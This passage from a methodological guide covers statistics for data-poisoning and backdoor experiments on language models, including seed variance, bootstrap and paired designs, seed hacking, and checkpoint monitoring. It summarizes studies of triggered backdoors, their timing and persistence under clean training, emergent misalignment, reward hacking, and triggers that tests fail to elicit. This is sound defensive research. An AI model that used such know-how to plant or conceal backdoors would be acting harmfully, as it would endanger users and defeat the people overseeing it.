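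That is a lot of computation when the main experiment may need only 20 runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds. Knopov and Shvai recommend only four to six runs per method, but with the measured variance replaced by its upper 80% confidence limit. For a pilot of five runs per method, this correction increases the standard deviation by about a third. They simulated the whole procedure on the 1,000 classifiers, using pilots of that size and aiming for 80% power. Experiments planned with the measured standard deviation had only 60% to 66% power. The correction raised power to between 78% and 80%, but the experiments took about one and a half times as many runs.

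Using pilot runs to decide how many more to do seems a sensible compromise for poisoning experiments in the transition zone, but it won't protect against a rare kind of run that the pilot missed. Because the pilot results determine the number of later runs, researchers should also leave the pilot runs out of the final test unless they use a method designed to include them.

### Resampling whole runs

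The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without assuming a normal distribution. For a mean ASR, the researcher randomly draws as many runs as the experiment contains, with replacement, and calculates their mean. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the means form the interval. The researcher must draw whole runs, with all their test results, because resampling individual prompts would treat answers from the same network as independent, which is the pooling mistake described in the first section.

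Suppose three runs with 100 prompts each have attack success rates of 40%, 60% and 80%. Resampling the 300 answers gives an interval of roughly 54% to 66%, and collecting more answers from the same three networks would narrow it. Knopov and Shvai simulated such intervals for two training methods whose scores varied considerably between runs. The 95% intervals contained the true difference between the methods only about 53% of the time, whether each method had two runs or twelve.

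Resampling the three runs gives an interval of 40% to 80%. That is still too narrow, since the calculation in the first section gave 10% to beyond 100%. A bootstrap mean can't fall outside the range of the runs. One resample in 27 consists of the lowest run three times, and one in 27 consists of the highest run three times, so the interval already covers that whole range.

Recommendations for the minimum number of runs differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) reports that bootstrap intervals are good with as few as ten runs but too narrow with three. When an experiment covers several tasks, the paper resamples the runs separately for each task. Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs because it produced too many false positives with small samples in their tests. With only a few runs, the interval based on the standard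 error is safer, and listing every ASR helps.

Checkpoints from the same run aren't separate runs, so they need to be grouped together when standard errors are calculated. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) does this and counts only training runs from different seeds as replicates.

Researchers who want to generalize to new prompts can resample the prompts as well. In each repetition, they should use the same resampled prompts for every run, since the runs in the experiment also shared their prompts.

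### Pairing conditions by seed

In a paired design, each seed produces one run in each condition, and the analysis uses the differences within pairs. If ρ is the correlation between the paired results, and both conditions have the same standard deviation, the number of pairs needed is

n = 15.7 × (1 − ρ) × (s/D)²

Pairing reduces the number of runs needed by 90% when the correlation is 0.9. It saves no runs when the correlation is zero, and it takes more runs than an unpaired design when the correlation is negative.

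In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) found large benefits from pairing in a simulated economy. A government learned to set taxes, with or without the option of paying everyone a basic income, and Sharma ran both versions with the same 22 seeds. The correlations between the two versions' results were between 0.68 and 0.99 for output and wealth inequality. In one experiment, basic income lowered the measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for this reduction was 0.027 to 0.052 with pairing, but included zero without it.

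In other experiments, the same seed may not produce similar results in two conditions. In ten matched pairs of the small CIFAR-10 classifiers, Knopov and Shvai found a correlation of −0.23 between results with two optimizers and −0.44 between results with two activation functions (the nonlinear step in each layer). With only ten pairs, the true correlations could well be zero. If the estimates were accurate, a new experiment comparing the optimizers would need 18 matched pairs but only 14 unmatched runs per condition, and one comparing the activation functions would need 14 matched pairs but only 10 unmatched runs per condition.

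Pairing works better when the conditions share more than a seed. Applying several defences to the same poisoned network, for example, holds training constant. Using the same targets helps too, as it did when Geiping and colleagues compared attacks. Ootani's runs with the same seed also gave correlated results, because the conditions differed only in the number of threads. The standard error of the difference between the two success rates is 2.3 points when calculated from the pairs, compared with 3.6 if the runs were unrelated.

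Sharma's statement that pairing loses no efficiency when the correlation is zero is true of the variance, but pairing can still widen the confidence interval in a small experiment. Three pairs provide only three differences from which to estimate a standard deviation, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.3, compared with 2.8 for six unpaired runs with equal variances. Pairing typically narrows the interval only if the correlation is above about 0.58 with three pairs, or about 0.14 with ten.

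Researchers should choose the analysis before they see the results. An unpaired analysis of matched runs makes the interval too wide when the matched runs are positively correlated and too narrow when they are negatively correlated.

### When repeats cost too much

The strongest objection to doing this many runs is the computing time, but this is a minor problem for small models. On the hardware that Choi and colleagues used, 59 runs took less than seven minutes for BERT-base, a language model with 110 million weights, and about 2.6 hours for adapters on a model with 14 billion weights. The models that Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned took about an hour each, so 29 runs would take about 29 hours on one processor. Carlini and Terzis's models took about 100 hours each, so 29 runs would take about 2,900 hours. That many runs would not be feasible for a 13-billion-weight model trained from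 scratch.

Researchers who can't afford more runs can make a narrower claim, for example that an attack is possible rather than that it is reliable.

Researchers can also choose which settings to repeat. Lelle spread 30 adapters over ten poison counts, which is a good way to see how the mean ASR rises. Training all 30 with 20 poisoned examples would have been much more informative about how often an attack of that size works. Repeats are usually most useful in the transition zone and for the comparison that the main conclusion depends on.

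### Attackers who can train repeatedly

Another objection is that average success hardly matters to an attacker who can train many models and keep the best one, as someone who trains poisoned adapters and uploads them to a public site can. If each run succeeds with probability p, at least one of m runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. For p = 0.2, the attacker needs five runs on average, and 14 runs give a 95% chance of success.

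The run success probability is still needed, because it determines how many runs the attacker needs on average. A defence that lowers it from 80% to 20% only raises that average from 1.25 to 5. For this kind of attacker, the expected number of runs may be more useful to report than the mean ASR.

An attacker who poisons data that someone else will use can train their own models to find an effective set of poisoned examples, but they can't choose the victim's seed or ask for another run. The right measure for this attacker is the probability that a single new run succeeds.

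The best of several models also tends to look better than it is. With 60 test inputs, the standard error of an ASR can be as high as 6.5 points, so the highest ASR probably reflects luck in testing as well as in training. The selected model's ASR should be measured again on inputs that weren't used to select it.

### Fixed seeds and reproducibility

Many authors fix one seed so that others can reproduce their results. Choi and colleagues checked the documentation of a random sample of 198 fine-tuned language models from a public site. The documentation listed a fixed seed for 110 models, and for 92 of those the seed was 42. It included results from more than one training run for only three models.

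An experiment with a published list of 30 seeds is as reproducible as an experiment with one, and it also shows how much the results vary. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) classifies using only one fixed seed as risky and reports that the practice was still widespread in language research. Even a fixed seed may not reproduce the same network, for the reasons given in the first section, so *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* advises researchers to record their seeds but also to plan for variation.

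### Choosing seeds after seeing the results

Doing more runs doesn't protect against chance if researchers choose which seeds to report. Suppose an attack has a mean ASR of 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 points and a roughly normal distribution. The highest three of ten runs will average about 81% and the lowest three about 39%. If a researcher reported the highest three as undefended runs and the lowest three as defended ones, a useless defence would appear to lower the ASR by about 42 points.

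*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) notes that it was not uncommon for papers to report only the top few of several runs. Researchers can also select favorable seeds without intending to mislead. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) points out that researchers who keep adjusting a model until its score improves are also searching for a lucky seed, because each adjustment changes the random course of training. Using new seeds for the final evaluation removes this advantage. Geiping and colleagues, for example, used separate seeds for tuning and testing.

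Some false positives remain even with honest selection. Colas and colleagues compared two groups of five runs and found a significant difference (p = 0.031), although both groups used the same algorithm. At a 5% significance level, this happens in about one comparison in 20, so a paper that makes many comparisons is more likely to report at least one false positive. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) simulates "seed hacking", where researchers deliberately pick seeds that favour their method. It uses the 5% rate as its baseline, at which random seeds would produce about 50 false improvements in 1,000 experiments.

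### When to stop adding runs

Adding runs until a result looks convincing also produces false claims. An attack that works in exactly 90% of runs has a 4.7% chance of succeeding in all of the first 29. If researchers discard each series that contains a failure and start again, the chance of getting a perfect series within five tries rises to 21%.

A plan with more than one stopping point can avoid this by dividing the permitted risk of a false claim between them. Choi and colleagues recommend setting this division before the first run. For example, if each of two stages is allowed a 2.5% risk, researchers could claim a success probability above 90% after 36 runs without a failure. If any of those runs failed, they would continue to 54 runs and make the claim only if no more than one of the 54 had failed. The total risk of a false claim is then below 5%.

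Stopping early is harmless when the claim has already failed. If the plan requires 29 successes in 29 runs, the remaining runs can be cancelled after a single failure. For an attack that works half the time, the first failure comes after two runs on average, so a demanding test needs far fewer runs when the attack is unreliable. However, the proportion of successes in such an experiment can't be used as an ordinary estimate of the success rate, because the series always ends with a failure or a perfect score.

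### What to report

Readers can check most claims about an attack if its authors report the following:

- the number of runs they started in each condition, including failed and discarded ones, and the rule for stopping
- the seeds, what each seed controlled and whether the poisoned examples changed between runs
- the poison count, the total amount of training data and the results of clean models trained in the same way
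- the ASR and clean accuracy of every run, with the number of test inputs
- the ASR threshold for a successful run, and whether they chose it before seeing the results
- what every "±" or shaded band means, and whether the calculation treats runs or prompts as independent
- which runs share seeds, targets or data, and whether the analysis pairs them
- how they selected any model that they present as an example

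## Checkpoint monitoring for late changes in behaviour

The ASR measured at the end of training could differ from the ASR measured earlier or later. Checkpoint monitoring means saving copies of the model throughout training and testing each one to find out when a behaviour appears and whether it lasts.

### The procedure

1. Before training starts, decide at which steps to save a checkpoint, for example every 50.
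2. Run the same tests on every checkpoint. They should cover inputs with the trigger, inputs with a similar phrase, ordinary inputs, and held-out tasks unrelated to the training data.
3. Record the training loss separately, and don't use it to decide which checkpoints are worth testing.
4. Repeat the run with other seeds and the same tests.
5. If a result seems to change, test that checkpoint and the one before it again on new inputs.

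Inputs containing a phrase similar to the trigger show how precise a backdoor is. Souly and colleagues use the term near-trigger accuracy for the share of these inputs on which the model behaves normally. If this share is low, the model also reacts to phrases that the attacker did not choose.

Researchers should fix the tests in advance because the choice of questions can change the result considerably. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example from the first study of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. In that study, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards for their interesting results, compared with 6% on 48 questions they had registered beforehand.

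Extra seeds are most useful where results vary. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples, they ran two seeds for most poison counts but three for counts from 30 to 60, because the variance was higher there.

### Why the loss can fall smoothly while behaviour changes

Training loss is an average over all the data, and poisoned text may be a tiny part of it. In the 13B models with 250 poisoned documents, about 1.6 tokens in a million were poisoned. If such a model suddenly learned the backdoor and the loss on those tokens dropped by 5, the average loss would fall by 0.000008, which is too small to notice in a plot.

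Behaviour can also jump because it depends on which answer the model ranks first. Suppose a classifier has two labels, and training slowly raises the probability of the attacker's label on triggered inputs from 45% to 55%. The loss on those inputs, −ln p, falls gradually from 0.80 to 0.60, but if all the inputs behave alike, the ASR goes from 0% to 100% as the probability passes 50%.

Many abrupt improvements can add up to a smooth loss curve if they happen at different times. If a model learns a hundred skills one after another and each removes 1% of the loss, no single step stands out. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looks for such steps by separating the loss by example and by direction of change in the weights. The paper tests this method on a model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by their loss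 curves showed when the model learned each digit position. Separating each example's loss by direction also showed when the model learned to carry a digit.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports a similar mismatch between loss and behaviour under all five of its seeds. Several measures of the models' output changed within the same few epochs, while training and validation loss showed nothing unusual. The average length of correctly spelled words, for example, rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters.

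### Progress measures for grokking

A progress measure changes gradually before an abrupt change in behaviour and tracks its cause. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed two such measures for a small network that added numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113). They trained it on 30% of all possible sums for 40,000 epochs. The network soon got every training sum right but failed on the others until around epoch 10,000.

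From the finished network's weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how it added. It turned each number into a rotation around a circle and combined the rotations, using waves of five particular frequencies. They then went back through training and calculated two quantities:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only these five frequencies (and a constant) remain in the network's output. It falls as the rotation method improves.
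- Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when the five frequencies are removed. It rises as the network comes to rely on them.

During the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized its training sums. From then until epoch 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, but the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss then dropped suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorized solution. Anyone who tested only the network's answers at epoch 9,000 would have concluded that it had just memorized the sums, although it had already formed the rotation method.

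These measures could not have given warning during the original run, because calculating them required the frequencies of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the change would come. For a backdoor with a known trigger, a simpler candidate is the probability that the model gives to the attacker's output. Researchers can record this probability, as Koilakos and colleagues did for finished DNA models, and check whether it rises before the output itself appears.

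### Misalignment that appears late in fine-tuning

Schreiber and Goldstein used checkpoints to find out when emergent misalignment begins. They fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights, on insecure code for about 40 steps with two random seeds. At each checkpoint, the model completed each of 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They compared these scores with those of the same model fine-tuned on secure code, because any fine-tuning can do some damage.

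Seven combinations of model and seed became significantly misaligned, mostly after the model had nearly finished learning the coding task. The table shows the last checkpoint before misalignment became significant, and how much of the task the model had learned by then. It also shows the last checkpoint before a significant decline on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

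| Model | Seed | Last step before misalignment | Task learned by then | Last step before untruthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93% | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 99% | about 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 97% | no decline |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75% | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100% | no decline |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87% | 32 |

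Someone who had trained Qwen3-235B with only seed 100 might have recommended stopping at step 24, which would have been too late under seed 200. One kind of test is also not enough. Under seed 200, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base passed the alignment test until step 36 but became less truthful almost immediately. Under seed 100, its truthfulness held until step 20.

The reported step numbers are inexact. Schreiber and Goldstein say they saved a checkpoint every five steps, but most of the steps they report are multiples of four. A finding of "no significant misalignment" also depends on the number of completions, because a larger sample could reveal a smaller change and therefore an earlier onset.

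Three of the 12 models became significantly misaligned under only one seed, but this doesn't prove that the seed mattered. Under seed 100, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base scored 1.34 points worse than its secure-code counterpart, and this difference was not significant, although Qwen3-235B's smaller differences of 1.02 and 1.21 points were.

Misalignment can appear early. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average after learning 39% of the task. No checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the task was still aligned. This is probably because the alignment test includes questions about people's safety, a subject close to what the training data taught.

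Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen and Phi-4 models on several kinds of bad advice and on insecure code. They also found that in most cases misalignment increased steadily as the training loss fell, with some fluctuation. The loss is a useful guide to behaviour in such cases, but nobody can identify them in advance without testing the behaviour itself.

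### Abilities that disappear and return

Some changes reverse within a short period of training. Wen, Wu and colleagues, in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested published checkpoints of open language models on problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one test, the prompt contained three solved arithmetic problems with the answers 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. Continuing the series gives 4, while doing the subtraction gives 8.

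OLMo3 32B, an open model, got 81% of these right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Someone who tested only the first and last of these checkpoints would have reported a stable ability, while testing only the middle one would have led them to report that the model couldn't do the task.

Wen and colleagues checked other explanations for the swings. Accuracy on ordinary tests changed smoothly, so the swings did not come from a generally noisy evaluation. The probabilities of the answers swung too, which rules out a pure threshold effect like the one in the two-label example. One further training step hardly changed the results, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. But each model was pretrained only once, so it is unknown whether another seed would produce swings at the same points.

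A checkpoint that failed one dataset often passed a similar one. In a test that reversed the meaning of "positive" and "negative", the correlation between results on two sets of film reviews was only 0.43. Results on paraphrases of the same reviews agreed closely. Retesting on new inputs of the same kind can therefore confirm a change, but it doesn't show how far the change extends to other inputs.

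### Resuming training from Pythia checkpoints

For their smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues used checkpoints to avoid pretraining a model from scratch each time. Pythia is a family of open language models whose developers published the training code, the intermediate checkpoints and the state of the optimizer, so others can resume training from a chosen point under nearly the original conditions. Souly and colleagues used the version with 6.9 billion weights and tried to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. The ASR was the share of triggered outputs that switched.

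The main experiment resumed training halfway, after about 71,000 of 143,000 batches, and mixed in poisoned text. It varied the share of poisoned examples in a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

The attack looked more effective in runs with more frequent poisoning when runs were compared at the same training step. When Souly and colleagues instead compared runs after the same number of poisoned examples, the curves for different frequencies nearly coincided. But runs with more poisoned examples in each batch needed more of them in total to reach the same ASR. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, so a given number of poisoned examples is enough only if they are spread over enough batches.

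They also tested whether poison works better early or late in pretraining. They resumed from checkpoints at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on up to ten fully poisoned batches, with three seeds. At the same low learning rate, all three checkpoints reached a high attack success rate after four batches. At each checkpoint's original learning rate, about the same number of batches was enough, but the results at 35,000 were noisier because the learning rate was higher there and each batch moved the weights further. A single test after one or two batches would therefore be a poor way to compare early and late poison at the original learning rates.

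### Decay under further clean training

A backdoor that works immediately after poisoning may weaken as the model continues to train on clean data. Souly and colleagues poisoned the late Pythia checkpoint with five batches, then trained it on clean data to the end of the original schedule, about 1,000 steps later. The ASR fell roughly logarithmically, which means it dropped about as much between clean steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Because most of the decline comes soon after the poisoning stops, tests need to be more frequent then than later.

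Near-trigger accuracy changed in the opposite direction. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly stopped this, although the backdoor still partly worked. Clean accuracy never changed. A tester who tried a phrase similar to the trigger would therefore have been more likely to notice the backdoor at the earlier checkpoint than in the final model.

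In another experiment, Souly and colleagues produced three backdoors with different mixtures of poisoned and clean batches. All three had an ASR of nearly 100% when clean training began, but they weakened at different speeds. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A researcher could report either of these two mixtures as more persistent by choosing when to test. Souly and colleagues make no claim about what caused the difference, since they had only three curves. A difference between seeds could also have contributed.

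Training that directly opposes the backdoor works faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and 250 steps brought the ASR close to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples lowered the ASR to below 30%. These tests favour the defender, because the examples targeted the behaviour that the attacker had taught.

### Poison at the start or end of fine-tuning

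The order of the data also affects the final ASR. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They mixed the poisoned examples evenly into the harmless data, put them all at the beginning, or put them all at the end, and ran each condition five times.

Poisoning at the end of fine-tuning worked very well with 100 or more poisoned examples. Twenty were enough at the start but not at the end, even though no harmless training follows late poison. The harmless training that came before the late poison must have made the backdoor harder to learn, because that was the only difference. Fewer poisoned examples also sufficed at the end when 1,000 harmless examples came first than when 10,000 did. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for why harmless training has this effect.

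Their account of early poison is not entirely consistent. In one place they write that 20 examples are enough at the beginning, but in a figure caption they describe poison at the beginning as mostly ineffective. The amount of clean training that follows may partly explain the discrepancy, since about 100,000 harmless examples reduced the ASR to nearly zero however much poison the model had seen.

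These results also depend on the learning rate. When Souly and colleagues lowered it steadily during training, late poison worked much less well, because the model was barely changing by the time it saw the poisoned examples. Poison mixed evenly through the training data worked about as well as before. Reports on whether late poison works should therefore include the learning-rate schedule.

### How often to test

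If a change is permanent, every later test can detect it, and the spacing between tests only determines how precisely researchers can date its onset. Testing every 50 steps, for example, lets them date it to within 50 steps.

Tests can miss a temporary change that starts and ends between them. Suppose the ASR rises for 20 steps and then drops again, and the rise is equally likely to begin at any point between tests. With a test every 50 steps, the probability of testing during the rise is 20/50, or 40%. The probability of detecting the rise could be lower, because a test with few inputs could miss a small rise. With a test every 20 steps, there would always be a test during the rise.

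More seeds help if the rise comes at an independent time in each run. If one run has a 40% chance of detecting it, the chance that at least one of three runs does is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. But if the rise comes at the same step in every run, three runs with the same test schedule all detect it or all miss it, so the chance remains 40%. Staggering the schedules avoids this. For example, testing one run at steps 0, 50 and 100, another at 17 and 67, and the third at 33 and 83 leaves gaps of at most 17 steps in the combined schedule. However, researchers can then no longer compare the three runs at the same step.

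Storage limits how many checkpoints researchers can keep. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a 7-billion-weight model takes up 14 gigabytes, so 100 of them need 1.4 terabytes. LoRA adapters are far smaller. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) saved checkpoints at steps 100, 350 and 1,250 and then at growing intervals up to 30,800, because behaviour changes fastest early on. That schedule suits a study of how models learn grammar, but it is weakest for detecting late changes, because the late checkpoints are furthest apart.

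Saving checkpoints often and testing only some of them is a good compromise when testing uses most of the resources. If checkpoints are saved every 10 steps and the ASR is low at step 500 but high at step 1,000, a researcher can find the onset in at most six tests by repeatedly testing the middle checkpoint and halving the interval. This works only if the ASR crosses the threshold once, a condition that OLMo3's arithmetic performance would not have met.

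Researchers can also add tests when another behaviour appears. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of UK AISI, reproduced the set-up of an Anthropic experiment with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Models that found reward hacks, which are ways to earn the reward without properly doing the task, went on to behave badly in unrelated tests. The first reward hack would be a good time to start testing more often.

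### False alarms across checkpoints

More tests also produce more false alarms. Suppose a researcher trains three runs with 20 checkpoints each and tests every checkpoint for a change at the 5% significance level. Even if nothing ever changes, the expected number of false alarms is

3 × 20 × 0.05 = 3

If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. In practice they are not, because neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and are usually tested on the same inputs. The expected number of false alarms is still three, but they tend to come in clusters, which can look like a lasting change. With four kinds of test at each checkpoint, the expected number rises to 12.

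Comparing every checkpoint with the same starting model adds to the problem, because if that model happened to score unusually low on its test inputs, many later checkpoints will seem to have changed.

The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/60, or about 0.0008. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but an observed change must be about 1.7 times as large to be significant. Researchers could instead keep the 5% level for the first test, then retest each flagged checkpoint and its comparison checkpoint on fresh inputs. A false alarm has at most a 5% chance of recurring, so the expected number of false alarms falls from 3 to at most 0.15. The retest should use more inputs than the first test, so that it is unlikely to miss a real change.

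In a study of emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model under several learning-rate schedules and looked for a run that was better aligned than another despite a lower training loss. The largest such difference kept shrinking as they increased the number of test answers, so much of it was probably sampling error.

### Reporting the best checkpoint

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest ASR makes an attack look stronger than it is. Suppose the true ASR is 50% at all 20 checkpoints of a run, and each test uses 100 new inputs. The standard error is 5 points, and the highest of the 20 results will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, or about 59%. Averaging the highest results from three runs would still give about 59%. Testing every checkpoint on the same inputs reduces this bias, because the errors then tend to rise and fall together, but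 removing it requires retesting the chosen checkpoint on new inputs.

When the attack really is stronger at the best checkpoint than at the others, that checkpoint's ASR is the right figure for an attacker who trains the model and chooses which checkpoint to release. An attacker who only poisons the data can't choose when the victim stops training, so for that attacker researchers should report the ASR at the final checkpoint or at a step they fixed beforehand.

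The same problem affects success criteria. Ootani counted a run as successful if its accuracy reached 70% at any point, and under this rule testing more often can only increase the number of successes. Defences also look more effective if researchers report the checkpoint with the lowest ASR.

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training before misalignment appears, and on average their last safe checkpoints had learned 93% of the task. They identified these checkpoints after seeing the results, so a stopping rule fixed in advance may do worse on a new seed, as the Qwen3-235B example shows. Wen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by picking two OLMo3 checkpoints using their simple tests, then comparing them on different tests after further training. The checkpoint that had done better on the simple tests also did better on difficult science questions and was harder to trick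 into giving harmful answers.

### Intermediate checkpoints and shorter runs

The learning-rate schedule alone can make a halfway checkpoint differ from a finished run of half the length. If the learning rate falls linearly from 0.00005 to zero over 1,000 steps, it is still 0.000025 at step 500 and has averaged 0.0000375. In a complete run of 500 steps, it falls to zero and averages 0.000025. The halfway checkpoint has therefore trained at a 50% higher average learning rate and missed the final stage of small adjustments. Bowers and colleagues avoided this problem by training separately at each dataset size.

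This could change the ASR in either direction. More total learning may strengthen a backdoor, since Souly and colleagues found that higher learning rates reduced the number of poisoned examples required. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number needed for an ASR above 80% from 90 to 20. But results at a high learning rate may be noisier.

### Changes after training stops

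A run that shows no change by its last checkpoint may have ended too early. Nanda and colleagues would have seen no generalization if they had stopped at epoch 9,000, and the change took much longer with less weight decay. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an abrupt change during fine-tuning with LoRA that was not visible in the loss. The change did not occur within ten epochs at a quarter of the learning rate. This evidence is limited because the paper relies on its own unusual measure and one of its analyses covers only ten sentences. Still, it fits the general pattern that slower training delays changes.

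*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that tests of intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model. Tests of a final model likewise offer limited assurance about its behaviour after someone else trains it further. Continuing one run well beyond the planned end is a low-compute way to look for a delayed change, though it can't rule out one that comes even later.

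### Behaviour that the tests do not elicit

Researchers can find only behaviour that their tests bring out, however many checkpoints they save. Khilar gives the example of a model that correctly names the capital of Peru even when the user suggests a wrong answer, unless the question begins with a secret phrase. A tester couldn't work out the phrase from the model's ordinary answers and would have to guess it. Without it, the model would look equally normal at every checkpoint. Monitoring the ASR is therefore mainly useful to researchers who planted the backdoor themselves and know the trigger.

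Behaviour can stay hidden even when it has no secret trigger. Schreiber and Goldstein gave adversarial prompts to models whose training they had stopped before misalignment appeared. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B had both looked safe on the ordinary test. Under the adversarial prompts, DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved about as well as its counterpart trained on secure code, but Qwen3-235B behaved much like its fully trained, misaligned version.
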